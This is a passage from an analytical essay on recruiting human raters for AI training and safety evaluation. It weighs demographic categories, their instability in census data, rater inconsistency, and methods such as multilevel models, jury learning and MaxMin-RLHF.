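Even tags that people chose for each passage were imperfect. One Black woman wrote that the beauty advertisement could exclude people on lower incomes, but tagged the passage only with gender. Arzberger and colleagues suggest that workers sometimes fell back on familiar categories. (She also mentioned the pressure of gender norms, so her tag was incomplete rather than wrong.)

The study's method may have produced some of its findings. Before rating anything, the workers had to list their ethnicity, gender and ability, and they were later asked how their social identity had shaped their perception, which presupposes that it had. The study shows that people can connect different judgements with different parts of their identity when asked to, but not that those parts caused the judgements.

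A developer can reduce the problem with little effort by storing the wording of the question, the available options and the date with each answer. A later researcher could then see, for instance, that a rater recorded as "Southeast Asian" was not offered "South Asian" as an option.

### Reporting an average as the group's view

The finding "The Black raters in this sample gave scores 0.18 points higher on average" can become the generic sentence "Black people find these comments more offensive", which leaves out the sample, the size of the difference and the people to whom it doesn't apply. If 55% of a group prefers one reply, a report that the group prefers it is wrong about the other 45%. Phillips's third meaning fits this generalization well, because the generalization treats an average as the opinion of a single imaginary person.

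Adding that individuals vary, the usual remedy for essentialism, may not do much. Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, asked crowd workers to choose among five kinds of machine-written reply to 227 texts that implied stereotypes. Workers most often chose replies that extended the supposed trait to people in general, such as "Lots of people can be vain" in response to a claim that women are vain. They were least likely to choose replies that listed exceptions. Allaway and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which people kept their stereotypes by treating the exceptions as special cases.

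The study measured which replies people preferred, not whether the replies changed anyone's mind, and many of the machine-written exceptions were false. It still suggests a better way to report a difference between groups. A researcher could show how many men gave the same scores as the women, rather than adding that some women disagreed, so that readers see the overlap between the groups as clearly as the gap.

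### Giving a model the category

Conditioning a model on a category means including the category in its input, so that the same text produces a different answer for "woman" than for "man". If the model has no other information about the person, everyone in a category gets the same prediction. This step is the closest to Phillips's second meaning, because it uses only the category to explain a person's ratings. It can also predict differences that don't exist. In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, the profile for women made models rate comments more harshly, although real women rated those comments much as everyone else did.

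A model that also has a person's past ratings is less open to this objection, because those ratings can outweigh the group's average when it doesn't fit that person.

Phillips makes a similar distinction about forced marriage. Some European governments set a higher minimum age for marrying a partner from outside the European Union, on the grounds that some such marriages are forced. She rejects this because it applies evidence about some couples to all of them, but she accepts that police and social workers may use lists of risk factors to decide who might need help. A developer who uses group categories to find the kinds of text on which people disagree, and then collects more human ratings of those texts, is using them like a list of risk factors. Using the categories to fill in a missing person's judgement is more like setting the higher minimum age.

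### Reasons to keep using categories

Without group categories, a developer can't see whether a system treats groups unequally. Suppose that 900 White people and 100 Black people take a screening test for a rating job, and that 80% of the White candidates pass but only 40% of the Black candidates do. The overall pass rate is 76%, which doesn't reveal the gap. A candidate who complains might reveal one bad decision, but the developer would need to know the candidates' race to find the pattern. The gap would give the developer a reason to check the test, perhaps for questions whose "correct" answer reflects how the researchers themselves speak, though it wouldn't prove that the test is unfair.

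This defence doesn't require groups to have essences, since discrimination follows from how people classify others, and people can classify by categories that have no basis in nature. But it justifies less than developers might want, because a developer auditing a screening test needs only the counts for each group. The developer doesn't need to link anyone's race to their ratings, let alone train a model on that link.

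Phillips adds that arguing for equality on the grounds that everyone is the same tends to leave the dominant group's standards in place, a point she traces to feminist and critical race theory. In a rater pool that is 90% White, treating all raters as interchangeable makes White raters' judgements the standard in practice, even if nobody intends it.

In 1988 the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak offered a bolder defence, strategic essentialism, which means using a collective category such as "women" for a political purpose while rejecting it in theory. According to Phillips, Spivak was discussing historians who tried to work out how rebels saw the world from documents written by the people suppressing them. Spivak later distanced herself from what she saw as misuses of the idea.

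Strategic essentialism is a better defence for groups that speak for themselves than for companies that recruit raters from them. Blind users might campaign together for chatbots that describe pictures properly, disagree about everything else, and disband when they succeed. A company that adopts the category "blind" can't use the same defence, because it isn't a member of the group or accountable to its members. It may also keep the category in its database after the purpose that justified it has ended.

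In "Gender as Seriality" (1994), Iris Marion Young also tried to explain how people can belong together without sharing an identity. She borrowed Jean-Paul Sartre's distinction between a group and a series. Members of a group recognise one another and pursue a common purpose. Members of a series are connected only by the structures and objects around them, like people waiting at the same bus stop. On this account, women are a series. They face some of the same constraints, such as expectations about who looks after children, but they may experience these constraints differently and may not regard being a woman as an important part of who they are. A series can become a group when its members organise, and the group can later become a series again.

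Young's account of women as a series fits rating work well. Women who label data on a crowdwork platform have mostly never met, so they don't form a group whose view a developer could report. The developer may still have reason to recruit them if the system under test puts women in a situation that men don't face. Young's account also lets the developer check whether this reason holds. Phillips notes that the idea of women as a series would be in doubt if evidence showed that being a woman set no limits on a person's life. Similarly, if women have no distinctive experience with the system in a particular rating task, this reason for recruiting them disappears.

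The philosopher Alison Stone argues in *Essentialism and anti-essentialism in feminist philosophy* (2004) that strategic essentialism and Young's series both still describe women's social lives in essentialist terms, because both assume that women have something in common. She proposes instead that women have a genealogy, in which each woman takes up existing ideas of femininity and reworks them. Women in such a history may resemble those nearest to them without all sharing any one feature. If she is right, a few women can't represent the rest even on questions about being a woman, and a developer should recruit widely among women rather than look for typical ones.

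### Three approaches to categories

The sociologist Leslie McCall distinguished three ways of studying intersections, which Wang lists among the ideas behind her research on how practitioners choose raters. Researchers using the inter-categorical approach provisionally accept existing categories to measure inequalities between groups. Those using the intra-categorical approach study people in one intersection, often a neglected one, and how they differ from each other. Those using the anti-categorical approach question the categories themselves because they consider social life too complex and changeable for them.

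Recruiting equal numbers of raters from many groups is mainly an inter-categorical approach, as is checking pass rates for a screening test. It lets developers store categories and compare averages, as long as they treat the list of groups as provisional. Its weakness is that the list grows quickly. DIVE had about 24 people in each of 30 groups. Adding one yes-or-no question about disability would double the groups to 60 and require about 1,440 raters to keep them the same size. Leaving the question out saves money but hides any difference it would have revealed.

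Discussions with members of one community, as in STELA, are closer to the intra-categorical approach. They can reveal disagreements that an average would hide, but a developer who has studied only one intersection can't tell whether it is treated worse than others. Most objections to fixed labels are close to the anti-categorical approach, and they have the opposite difficulty from DIVE. A developer who abandoned categories completely would avoid mislabelling anyone but would have no way to detect discrimination.

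Wang's recommendations draw on more than one of these approaches. She suggests tools for exploring how a model changes when marginalised identities get more weight, but she also encourages practitioners to resist predefined categories and look at people's lived experience. Developers have to define an identity before they can give it more weight, so the two suggestions conflict if followed at the same time. They work better in sequence. In the screening example, the developer could use race to discover the gap in pass rates and then interview the Black candidates who failed. The developer might learn that most of them had learned English in Nigeria and read some of the test questions differently from the researchers. The developer could then fix those questions and, in the next round, ask candidates where they learned English.

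## Do group categories stay the same across time, countries and tasks?

A developer may ask raters for their race, age or politics once and use the answers for years, but some raters would answer differently later or on another country's form. Others would say a different part of their identity matters for the next task. Demographic data must be accurate to show disparities, such as a screening test failing more Black candidates than White ones.

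### Race answers ten years apart

*America's Churning Races* (Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014), the largest study of changing answers, linked the 2000 and 2010 US census responses of about 162 million people, more than half the population. About 9.8 million of them (6%) had a different answer on race or Hispanic origin in 2010. The linked sample wasn't representative of the country, so the researchers also applied each group's rate of change to everyone counted in 2000, which raised the estimate to 8.3%.

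Some categories were much more stable than others. Among non-Hispanic people, only 3% of those recorded as White in 2000 had a different answer in 2010, compared with 6% of those recorded as Black and 9% of those recorded as Asian. Answers changed far more often among American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people who had ticked several races. Liebler and colleagues also cite a survey in which census respondents answered the question again later in 2000. Only about 40% of those who had ticked several races on the census did so again.

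Census totals don't show most of this movement between groups because, for many groups, about as many people joined as left. Similarly, a rater pool's recorded racial mix could stay the same for ten years while many of the individual records went out of date.

Much of the 6% change over the decade seems to come from how people answer on a given day rather than from changes in identity. For example, a different member of the household may have filled in the form, or someone with a White mother and an American Indian father may have ticked both boxes once and one box the next time. The Census Bureau re-interviews a sample of households immediately after each census, and the race answer differed for 4% of people in 1990, 8% in 2000 and 6% in 2010. Few people can have rethought their race that quickly. The comparison with the ten-year figure is rough, since the linked data left out some people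 with complicated answers. In another study that Liebler and colleagues describe, 12% of adolescents reported one race at home and another at school.

How a developer should record raters' identities depends on why the raters' answers change. If identities change slowly, asking raters again every few years will keep the records accurate. If people with mixed backgrounds answer differently from one day to the next, asking again will only replace one partial answer with another, so it would be better to let them give several answers at once.

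### Identities that move with politics

Researchers often treat ethnicity and religion as causes of people's politics. In *Identity as Dependent Variable*, Egan (2020) tested whether politics also affects how people identify, using a representative panel that recorded the same Americans' identities and political affiliations over four years. Small but statistically significant shares of them changed how they described their ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or class. Their earlier party or ideology predicted these changes, which tended to be towards the identities typical of their own political side. In a Niskanen Center interview, *How Our Politics Changes Our Racial Views and Identities*, the researcher Alexander Agadjanian says 8% of Americans changed their racial identification between 2016 and 2020. Given the re-interview results, politics is unlikely to explain most of those changes.

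Changes like these can alter the gap between two groups' average ratings even if no individual's scores change. Suppose 100 religious raters give a set of comments an average offensiveness score of 2.8, and 100 non-religious raters give an average of 3.0. Ten liberals among the religious raters, whose own scores average 3.5, then start calling themselves non-religious. The religious average falls to 2.72, the non-religious average rises to 3.05, and the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.32. A researcher comparing the averages from before and after would wrongly think that religious and non-religious people's judgements had grown apart.

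### What a wrong record costs

Random mistakes usually have the opposite effect and make groups look more alike. Suppose a developer compares two equally large groups, A and B, but has filed 10% of each under the other. If the true averages are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the measured gap is

$$(0.9\mu_A + 0.1\mu_B) - (0.9\mu_B + 0.1\mu_A) = 0.8(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

The developer therefore measures 80% of the true gap, so a real difference of 0.5 points appears as 0.4. The developer would need about 56% more raters to detect the smaller gap as reliably as the true one.

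Misclassification affects small groups much more. Suppose a pool of 1,000 people has 100 minority members and 900 majority members, and the developer again misclassifies 10% of each. The minority category then contains 90 minority members and 90 majority members, so half the people in it are misclassified.

| Share of each group misfiled | Measured gap, two equal groups | Measured gap, a 10% minority and everyone else |
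|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% of the true gap | 84% |
| 5% | 90% | 67% |
| 10% | 80% | 49% |

These figures assume that raters recorded in the wrong group judge like the other members of their true group. But someone of mixed background who chooses a different category each time may well judge somewhere between the two groups, so neither category is exactly wrong.

### When the list of options changes

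A person's answer can also change because the form changes. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the standards for US federal data on race and ethnicity. These are meant to make the data comparable across federal datasets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). The previous standards, from 1997, had separate questions on race and Hispanic origin, so people who thought of "Hispanic" as their race found no matching option under race. Liebler and colleagues suggest this is one reason Hispanic respondents' race answers vary so much.

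OMB revised its standards for race and ethnicity data in March 2024. According to the Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024), agencies must now combine the race and ethnicity questions, add a "Middle Eastern or North African" category and collect more detailed answers. The 1997 standards counted people of Middle Eastern descent as White. A rater with Lebanese parents could therefore be labelled White in a dataset that uses the 1997 categories and Middle Eastern in one that uses the 2024 categories. She could also be labelled East Asian in DIVE, which drew its "EastAsian" raters partly from a recruitment platform's Middle Eastern category.

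Agencies are adopting the new list slowly. They had until September 2025 to submit plans for adopting it, but OMB (2025) extended the deadline to March 2026 and OMB (2026) extended it to March 2027, though the standards remained in effect. Talking Points Memo has since reported in *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* that the Census Bureau dropped a plan to improve its own race and ethnicity data. For some years, a developer who wants to match a rater pool to official US figures will have to check which list each source uses.

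### Categories that don't travel

The same word can describe different people in different countries. In Britain, "Asian" usually refers to people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent, whereas Americans more often use it for people of Chinese, Korean or Vietnamese descent. A study that pooled "Asian" raters from both countries could find a lot of disagreement among them because it had combined two populations. DIVE recruited in both countries and avoided this problem by treating South Asian and East Asian raters separately.

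Political labels can mean different things in different countries. An American who calls herself liberal is usually left of centre. In Germany the word is associated with the Free Democrats, a party that favours lower taxes and lighter regulation, while many German conservatives support public health insurance that American conservatives would oppose. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from liberals and conservatives recruited in both countries. If some of the German liberals were liberal in the German sense, combining them with American liberals would have much the same effect as putting them in the wrong group, and the true gap between left and right could be larger than the measured gap.

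Some countries don't record race in their official statistics. Germany records whether people have a migration background instead, so a developer can't match a pool of German raters to the country's racial make-up. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey of values matched participants by race only in the United States.

People who move to another country have to describe themselves using its racial categories. Liebler and colleagues note that some Latin American immigrants identify as mestizo or mulatto, terms that are missing from the US race question. In *Changing self-identification among immigrants in the United States*, Chen and Li (2025) looked for changes in immigrants' answers using national surveys from 2000 to 2021. The number of immigrants who arrived in a given year can only fall, as people die or leave, so if more of the 1995 arrivals call themselves multiracial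 in 2015 than in 2005, some of them must have changed their answer. Chen and Li found such increases among people who identified as White plus another race, and among those who wrote in an answer that wasn't printed on the form. However, the Census Bureau changed the question and its coding of written answers in 2020, which could account for some of the increase.

There is less evidence from elsewhere. *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011* cites Australian research in which about 10% of people recorded as Indigenous in 2006 had moved to a non-Indigenous category by 2011 or left the question blank. It also describes a British study which found that, among children of immigrants from the same country, those with better-off parents more often called themselves White British, while those who had done well themselves more often claimed a minority identity. Differences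 in ratings between White British raters and others could therefore partly reflect social class.

The recruitment platform's list of categories often matters more than the government's, because developers can directly recruit only the groups that the platform lets them filter by. The organisers of the public constitution for Claude ran into this limit with race. Even suitable filters may not produce a varied pool. Arzberger and colleagues adjusted theirs over several rounds to get a wider mix of gender, ethnicity and ability, but 17 of their 30 raters were White, 10 were Black and one was Asian.

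### Asking what mattered for each judgement

Instead of a fixed profile, Arzberger and colleagues used an adapted version of the Social Identity Map, an exercise researchers use to examine how their own background affects their work. Before rating the job and beauty advertisements, the crowd workers noted how their ethnicity, gender and ability had helped or hindered them in life. They later tagged passages with parts of their identity, and could choose from 11 suggestions, including class, religion and native language, or add their own.

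Several workers mentioned parts of their background that a standard profile would miss. One non-binary worker objected to the job advertisement's demand for confidence and tagged the passage with feminist activism and the sex assigned to them at birth. A woman drew on her psychological difficulties when thinking about disability. Others relied on imagination, including a man who had never experienced discrimination in hiring but could picture how upset he would be.

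The written explanations also show that people in the same category can react differently to the same text. One woman said a line promising "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. Another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough. A profile that recorded only "female" would not distinguish between them.

Some workers changed their views as they reflected. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that it asked for native English speakers and realised that this could exclude fluent bilingual applicants. Her revised view seems better because the problem was real, but the researchers had written the advertisements to contain such problems and then asked workers to look for links to identity. On a harmless text, the same questions might lead people to find unfairness that isn't there.

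The work also upset some people. In follow-up interviews, one man said it was emotional to remember his childhood efforts to fit in, and a White woman said she felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uneasy about sharing personal details until she was sure the platform would keep them private. A few workers gave very brief or irrelevant answers, such as the single word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret these answers as a deliberate refusal to put in more emotional effort, but haste or confusion could produce the same answers.

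The study had only 30 workers and two advertisements, too few to estimate how common any of these reactions are. Only five workers agreed to an interview, and they may have been the ones who liked the exercise most or had the most to say about it. No comparison group reread the advertisements without thinking about identity, so rereading alone might have produced the same changes of mind.

Cost would limit the method too. Workers spent an average of 32 minutes on the exercise, or 16 minutes per advertisement. At the study's pay rate of £9 an hour, having five people judge each of 1,000 texts this way would cost £12,000, compared with £750 if each judgement took one minute. Practised raters would be quicker, but a developer would probably still use the method only for the texts people disagree about most.

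### The same person, asked twice

A rater whose identity stays the same may still not give the same answer twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't express a preference. They draw on research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when a survey repeated its questions months later. Some people have no opinion but answer to be cooperative. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

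The researchers looked for contradictions in two datasets with 100-point scales, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies, and one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and one gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

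Those are extreme cases. The most useful figures on what is typical come from three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Three pairs are too few for a general estimate, and the paper's counts for the whole dataset don't quite agree with each other, so the percentages are rough.

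Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave different scores to the same reply. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference. The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so this share doesn't measure how often raters lack preferences. They treated inconsistent ratings of trivial content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes partly because the content was trivial. But some of those scores may have differed because PRISM raters often scored several models' replies side by side. A plain greeting might deserve a high score next to a rude reply and a low one next to a charming one.

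Demographics, ideology and psychological measures explained little or none of the variation in raters' consistency, so a developer can't get more consistent answers by recruiting from particular groups.

Developers who remove inconsistent raters as unreliable might be removing a more lenient point of view. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases results towards leniency, but the scale could produce the same pattern. A rater who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't contradict herself by 15 points, so she can look more consistent than someone who uses the whole scale.

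Raters' inconsistency also limits how well anything about them can predict a single score. In the earlier example of two groups rating a chatbot's reply, group membership explained about 4% of the variance in scores. If 40% of the variance in scores were momentary, averaging many ratings from each person would remove it, and group membership would explain about 7% of what remained. Group membership would therefore explain somewhat more of the variation in people's settled views than in their single ratings, but differences between individuals within each group would still explain far more.

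Asking raters the same question twice doesn't show whether they all understand it the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, and a developer might mistake their different readings of the instructions for a difference in values. The same could happen between countries if a translated word has a slightly different meaning.

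### Can a changeable category still be useful?

Raters aged 25–34 will all eventually leave that age band, but their age may still predict how they judge slang today. Blood type, by contrast, stays the same for life but doesn't predict whether someone will find a joke offensive. Unemployment may last only three months, but someone claiming benefits now can probably spot mistakes in a chatbot's advice about benefits that other raters would miss.

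When people change categories, that is evidence against treating a category as a fixed part of who they are, but the category may still help predict their ratings. Researchers have to test whether even a stable category is informative. Most Americans who call themselves White, Black or Asian give the same answer for years, but these groups may not rate a particular kind of output differently. Differences in ratings can also change while everyone stays in the same group. For example, if older people start using a slang word that once offended them, a gap between age groups in 2020 may have disappeared by 2026.

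OMB (2024) took a similar view when it revised the US standards. It kept racial and ethnic categories but acknowledged that these identities continue to evolve, so it set up a committee to review the categories regularly.

Whether a developer needs a rater's past or current group depends on what the record is for. Someone who was unemployed when she rated a benefits chatbot in March judged it as an unemployed person, so her March ratings should keep that label even if she found a job in April. If the developer wants unemployed raters for a new test in May, the March record is out of date and they need to ask her again.

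## How else can raters be chosen and their judgements combined?

Instead of choosing raters by group category, developers can choose people for what they know, recruit through organisations they trust, or draw raters at random. They can also replace majority voting with methods that preserve more of what individual raters think.

### Choosing people for what they know

The most direct alternative is to test for the knowledge a task needs, such as how to recognise coded insults against Black people. People who know the subject write questions with documented answers, and the developer hires whoever passes, whatever group they belong to.

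Some evidence suggests that experience affects ratings in ways that group categories miss. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement, cites a study in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academics. Fleisig and colleagues cite a hate speech study in which knowing people's social media use and whether they thought toxic content online was a problem made their ratings much easier to predict. Race helped too, but gender and education did not.

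Recruiting people because they think online toxicity is a problem would be risky, though. They will probably call more comments toxic, so the developer's choice of raters would also decide the result.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of how imprecise hiring by race can be. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and a chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. About 16 of 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with about 9 of 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual. But a developer who hired only Black raters would still have included about seven people who didn't call it unsafe and excluded about nine White raters who did.

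Testing costs money. In an earlier example, 30% of a group's members and 5% of other people had the knowledge a task needed. With a perfect test, finding 50 qualified raters would mean testing about 170 members of the group or 1,000 other people. At £9 an hour and ten minutes per test, the testing would cost about £250 or £1,500. A developer who hires only on test results still has a reason to advertise where members of the group will see it.

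### Working with community organisations

An organisation that represents disabled people or a religious minority can reach raters who would never join a crowdwork platform. Ideally, the developer approaches the organisation before settling the task, so that it can help decide what to ask raters as well as whom to recruit. They then agree on pay, who controls the data, and what the community gets in return.

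The support for this comes more from argument than from experiments. Fleisig and colleagues warn that asking minority groups for more and more ratings can burden them without improving the product for them. They point to one possible model, Indigenous data sovereignty, which is the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves. They also explain that developers seldom work this way because building a relationship with a community takes time, and institutions reward researchers for collecting data quickly.

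A developer could limit one organisation's influence over who takes part by recruiting through several organisations that disagree with one another, and by recruiting some people from the same community independently of them.

### Sampling at random and checking the shares

With random sampling, the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which groups matter. The developer draws names from a list that covers the population, invites those people, and asks which groups they belong to only after they agree to take part. The developer can then compare the answers with official figures to see which groups are missing.

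Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 15% of its members accept the invitation to rate, compared with 30% of everyone else. The minority then makes up only about 5% of the pool. To correct this, the developer can invite more people from the minority or count each of their ratings about 1.9 times. But the developer can check only the traits it asks about, so it could miss a surplus of people who like AI.

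Fleisig and colleagues argue that even a random pool can misrepresent the public if only a few people judge each item. If a group makes up 10% of the pool and each item has five raters, about 59% of items would have no rater from that group ($0.9^5$). Random sampling is also harder and slower than recruiting from a platform, because the developer needs a complete list of the population and has to persuade people who haven't volunteered.

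### Predicting each person's ratings

When each item has too few ratings, a developer can train a model to predict how every rater in the pool would have judged it. Xu and Jurgens sort such models into three families. The oldest assumes that each item has one true label, and estimates that label together with each rater's error rate, so a dissenting rating counts as a mistake. The other two families allow raters to disagree without one of them being wrong. The second has a shared component that processes the text and a separate output for each rater. The third represents each rater by a list of numbers learned from that person's ratings, which makes it practical to model thousands of people.

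These models work less well for people with unusual views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They hid 5% of the ratings, had each algorithm predict them, and compared its errors across raters within the same dataset. They measured a rater's disagreement by how often other people rated the same texts differently. For each standard deviation by which a rater's disagreement exceeded the average, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared range of the scale, or 0.4 on a five-point scale.

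The study included methods that predict the average rating for everyone, which are bound to do worse on people far from the average. These methods can't fully explain the result, because it held when the researchers left out any one of the six families of algorithm. Careless raters also disagree with others and are hard to predict. The study doesn't separate them from people with a consistent minority view, whom a developer would most want to model well.

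Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant evidence that predictions were less accurate for people who gave fewer ratings. They suggest that someone who withholds data for privacy reasons may lose little by doing so. But they compared people only within each dataset, so the result doesn't show whether a dataset with more ratings per person would produce a better model for everyone.

### Borrowing information for small groups

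A multilevel model is a statistical model that estimates many groups or individuals together and pulls each estimate towards the overall average. The pull is strongest where there is least data. This is useful for intersections, such as older Latino men, which may contain only a few raters. If $t$ is the variance between groups, $s$ the variance within them and $n$ the number of raters in a group, the group's own average gets a weight of

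$$w = \frac{nt}{nt + s}$$

and the overall average gets the rest. With the variances from the earlier example of two groups, $t = 0.0625$ and $s = 1.44$, a group of 20 raters has a weight of 0.46 and a group of 200 has a weight of 0.90. If either group scores outputs 0.6 points above the overall average, the model's estimate is 0.28 points above it for the group of 20 and 0.54 for the group of 200.

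Averaged over many groups of 20, this more than halves the expected squared error, from 0.072 to 0.033. But the error increases for groups that really are unusual, reaching about 0.12 for a group whose true average is 0.6 points from the overall average. The developer could easily conclude that a small group with distinctive views is much like everyone else. Models of individual raters also borrow information between people, which may be one reason they do worse on dissenters.

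A better-designed model can reduce the problem by pulling a group's estimate towards a more suitable value than the overall average. For older Latino men, that value can be the sum of the average effects of being older, Latino and male.

Homan and colleagues used multilevel models to study how 252 raters in the United States and India judged the safety of 1,340 chatbot conversations. Their model gave each rater and each conversation its own starting level, and pulled these levels towards the average as just described. The researchers then estimated the effects of race, gender, age and education, and of race combined with each of the other three.

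Race alone had no clear effect for most groups, but some combinations of race and gender did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to judge conversations unsafe, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to do so. Including combinations in the model raised the share of variation explained by the recorded variables only from 28.1% to 29.7%, and Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the models with and without them had roughly the same predictive power.

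The model treated the estimates for intersections as ordinary coefficients with only weak limits on their size, so it did not pull them towards each other in the way the formula above does for groups. The effect is clearest for the ten Indigenous raters. Those without education beyond high school were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71. Homan and colleagues call the link clear, although the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. Stronger pooling would have moved the estimate towards the average and narrowed the interval, but only data from more Indigenous raters could show whether the effect is real.

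### Convening a jury

Once a model can predict individual raters' scores, someone has to decide whose predictions count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has the developer decide explicitly, by specifying the kind of person who should fill each of 12 seats on a jury, such as a Black woman or a conservative. The system picks matching raters at random, predicts each one's score for a new comment and averages the 12 predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same composition and uses the median jury's result.

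The researchers trained the jury learning system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 people. They tested it on comments with no ratings in the training data. Its predictions of individual ratings were wrong by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier and 0.81 for a version of the system that knew raters' groups but not their identities. Group categories alone achieved just under a third of the improvement over the standard classifier. The standard classifier's average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62.

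Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to design juries. The 16 juries that the researchers could analyse had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original dataset. On average, they changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions on whether a comment was toxic. The changes were concentrated among the comments that raters disagreed on most.

The 13.6% reflects both the jury's composition and the different, more accurate model that the juries used. Running the same model with the dataset's original mix of people would separate the two effects. Some of the changed decisions must also have been close calls. Suppose one group's predicted score for a comment is 1.3, another's is 0.8, and the system labels anything with a score of 1 or more as toxic. A jury with four members from the first group averages 0.97 and a jury with five averages 1.01,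 so replacing one member changes the decision. The system can search for the smallest change in membership that would reverse a decision, which would alert a developer to such cases.

Jury learning predicts each juror's judgement individually but still uses group categories to allocate the jury's seats. Gordon and colleagues hope that developers will publish their juries so that others can challenge them. But a developer could also keep trying juries until one gives the desired answer, then point to that jury when someone complains. The jurors are predictions based on real people's old ratings, and those people never see the comment, discuss it or learn that they were on a jury.

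### Groups discovered from the ratings

Another approach looks for groups in the ratings themselves. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train several reward models instead of one. They use expectation-maximization, a standard method for sorting data when nobody knows the categories in advance. It starts with a rough guess at several reward models, estimates which model best fits each rater's choices, retrains the models accordingly, and repeats these steps until little changes. The language model then learns to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

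$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u} F_u(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model's behaviour, and $F_u$ is the average reward that group $u$'s reward model gives it, minus the usual drift penalty.

The case for several reward models begins with a proof about the failure of a single one. If a group makes up a share $\eta$ of the pool, the distance between the single reward model and the one that would suit the group is at least

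$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\eta)}{4D}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $D$ limits the size of the numbers that represent each text. The guaranteed shortfall is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences. The researchers call their main theorem an impossibility result, but it rules out only a single reward model that suits every group perfectly.

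Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on film reviews, with a majority that cared about positive sentiment and a minority that cared about brevity. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews that were not concise, and the researchers report that their method did better. The experiment was a favourable case because a review can be both positive and short. No answer would satisfy both groups if one wanted a chatbot to answer a question and the other wanted it to refuse.

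The method also depends on knowing which group is worst off, and comparisons between outputs can't settle that. In the earlier example, group A mostly preferred output 1 and group B strongly preferred output 2. If both reward models give output 2 a score of 0, output 1 scores 0.85 for A and −2.20 for B. Leaving aside the drift penalty, the rule chooses output 2 because output 1 would leave B with the lowest score. Adding 4 to both of B's scores doesn't change the choices B's reward model predicts, because these depend only on the difference between the scores. But A now has the lower score for both outputs, so the rule chooses output 1. Someone therefore has to choose a common scale for the groups, and that choice can change which output the rule selects.

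*MPO* (2025) proposes a method that needs less computation than MaxMin-RLHF. It argues that MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of computation because it needs several reward models, and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable.

### Do discovered groups escape the problem?

Unlike sorting raters by race or gender, clustering them by their choices guarantees groups that are relevant to the task and doesn't require anyone to disclose anything sensitive. But a developer can still treat a cluster as fixed and uniform, for example by naming it "the traditionalists", storing that name beside each rater and using it for tasks on which those raters disagree with one another.

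Some clusters may not reflect real divisions among raters. If the developer asks for two clusters, the method will usually return two, even when opinion varies smoothly from one extreme to the other. Two people just either side of the dividing line may then have more in common with each other than with most of their own cluster. A simple check is to cluster the raters separately on each half of the items and see whether the same people end up together. If the clusters reflect a real difference in outlook, they should, at least for similar tasks.

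Clustering can also miss a small minority, especially one that differs from other people on only a few items. Suppose 5% of raters recognise a coded insult and choose the reply without it 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses at random. Picking the clean reply once raises the chance that a rater belongs to the minority from 5% to only about 9%, and it takes six such choices in a row to raise it above 50%. If insults appear in 2% of comparisons, a rater would have to judge about 300 pairs to see six. With less data, the method will probably put the minority into larger clusters, and a rule that protects the worst-off cluster won't protect its members.

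A handful of trolls who consistently reward abuse could also form their own cluster, and the same rule would mistakenly protect their preferences. So a developer should check what each cluster prefers before protecting it.

### Asking for reasons before a final rating

All these methods treat a rater's first rating as final. Raters could instead give a second rating after the kind of exchange of written reasons that Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest. They would judge an item alone, write a short reason, read the others' reasons and then rate the item again. The first ratings would still record each rater's independent opinion, because they would be collected before anyone saw the others' reasons.

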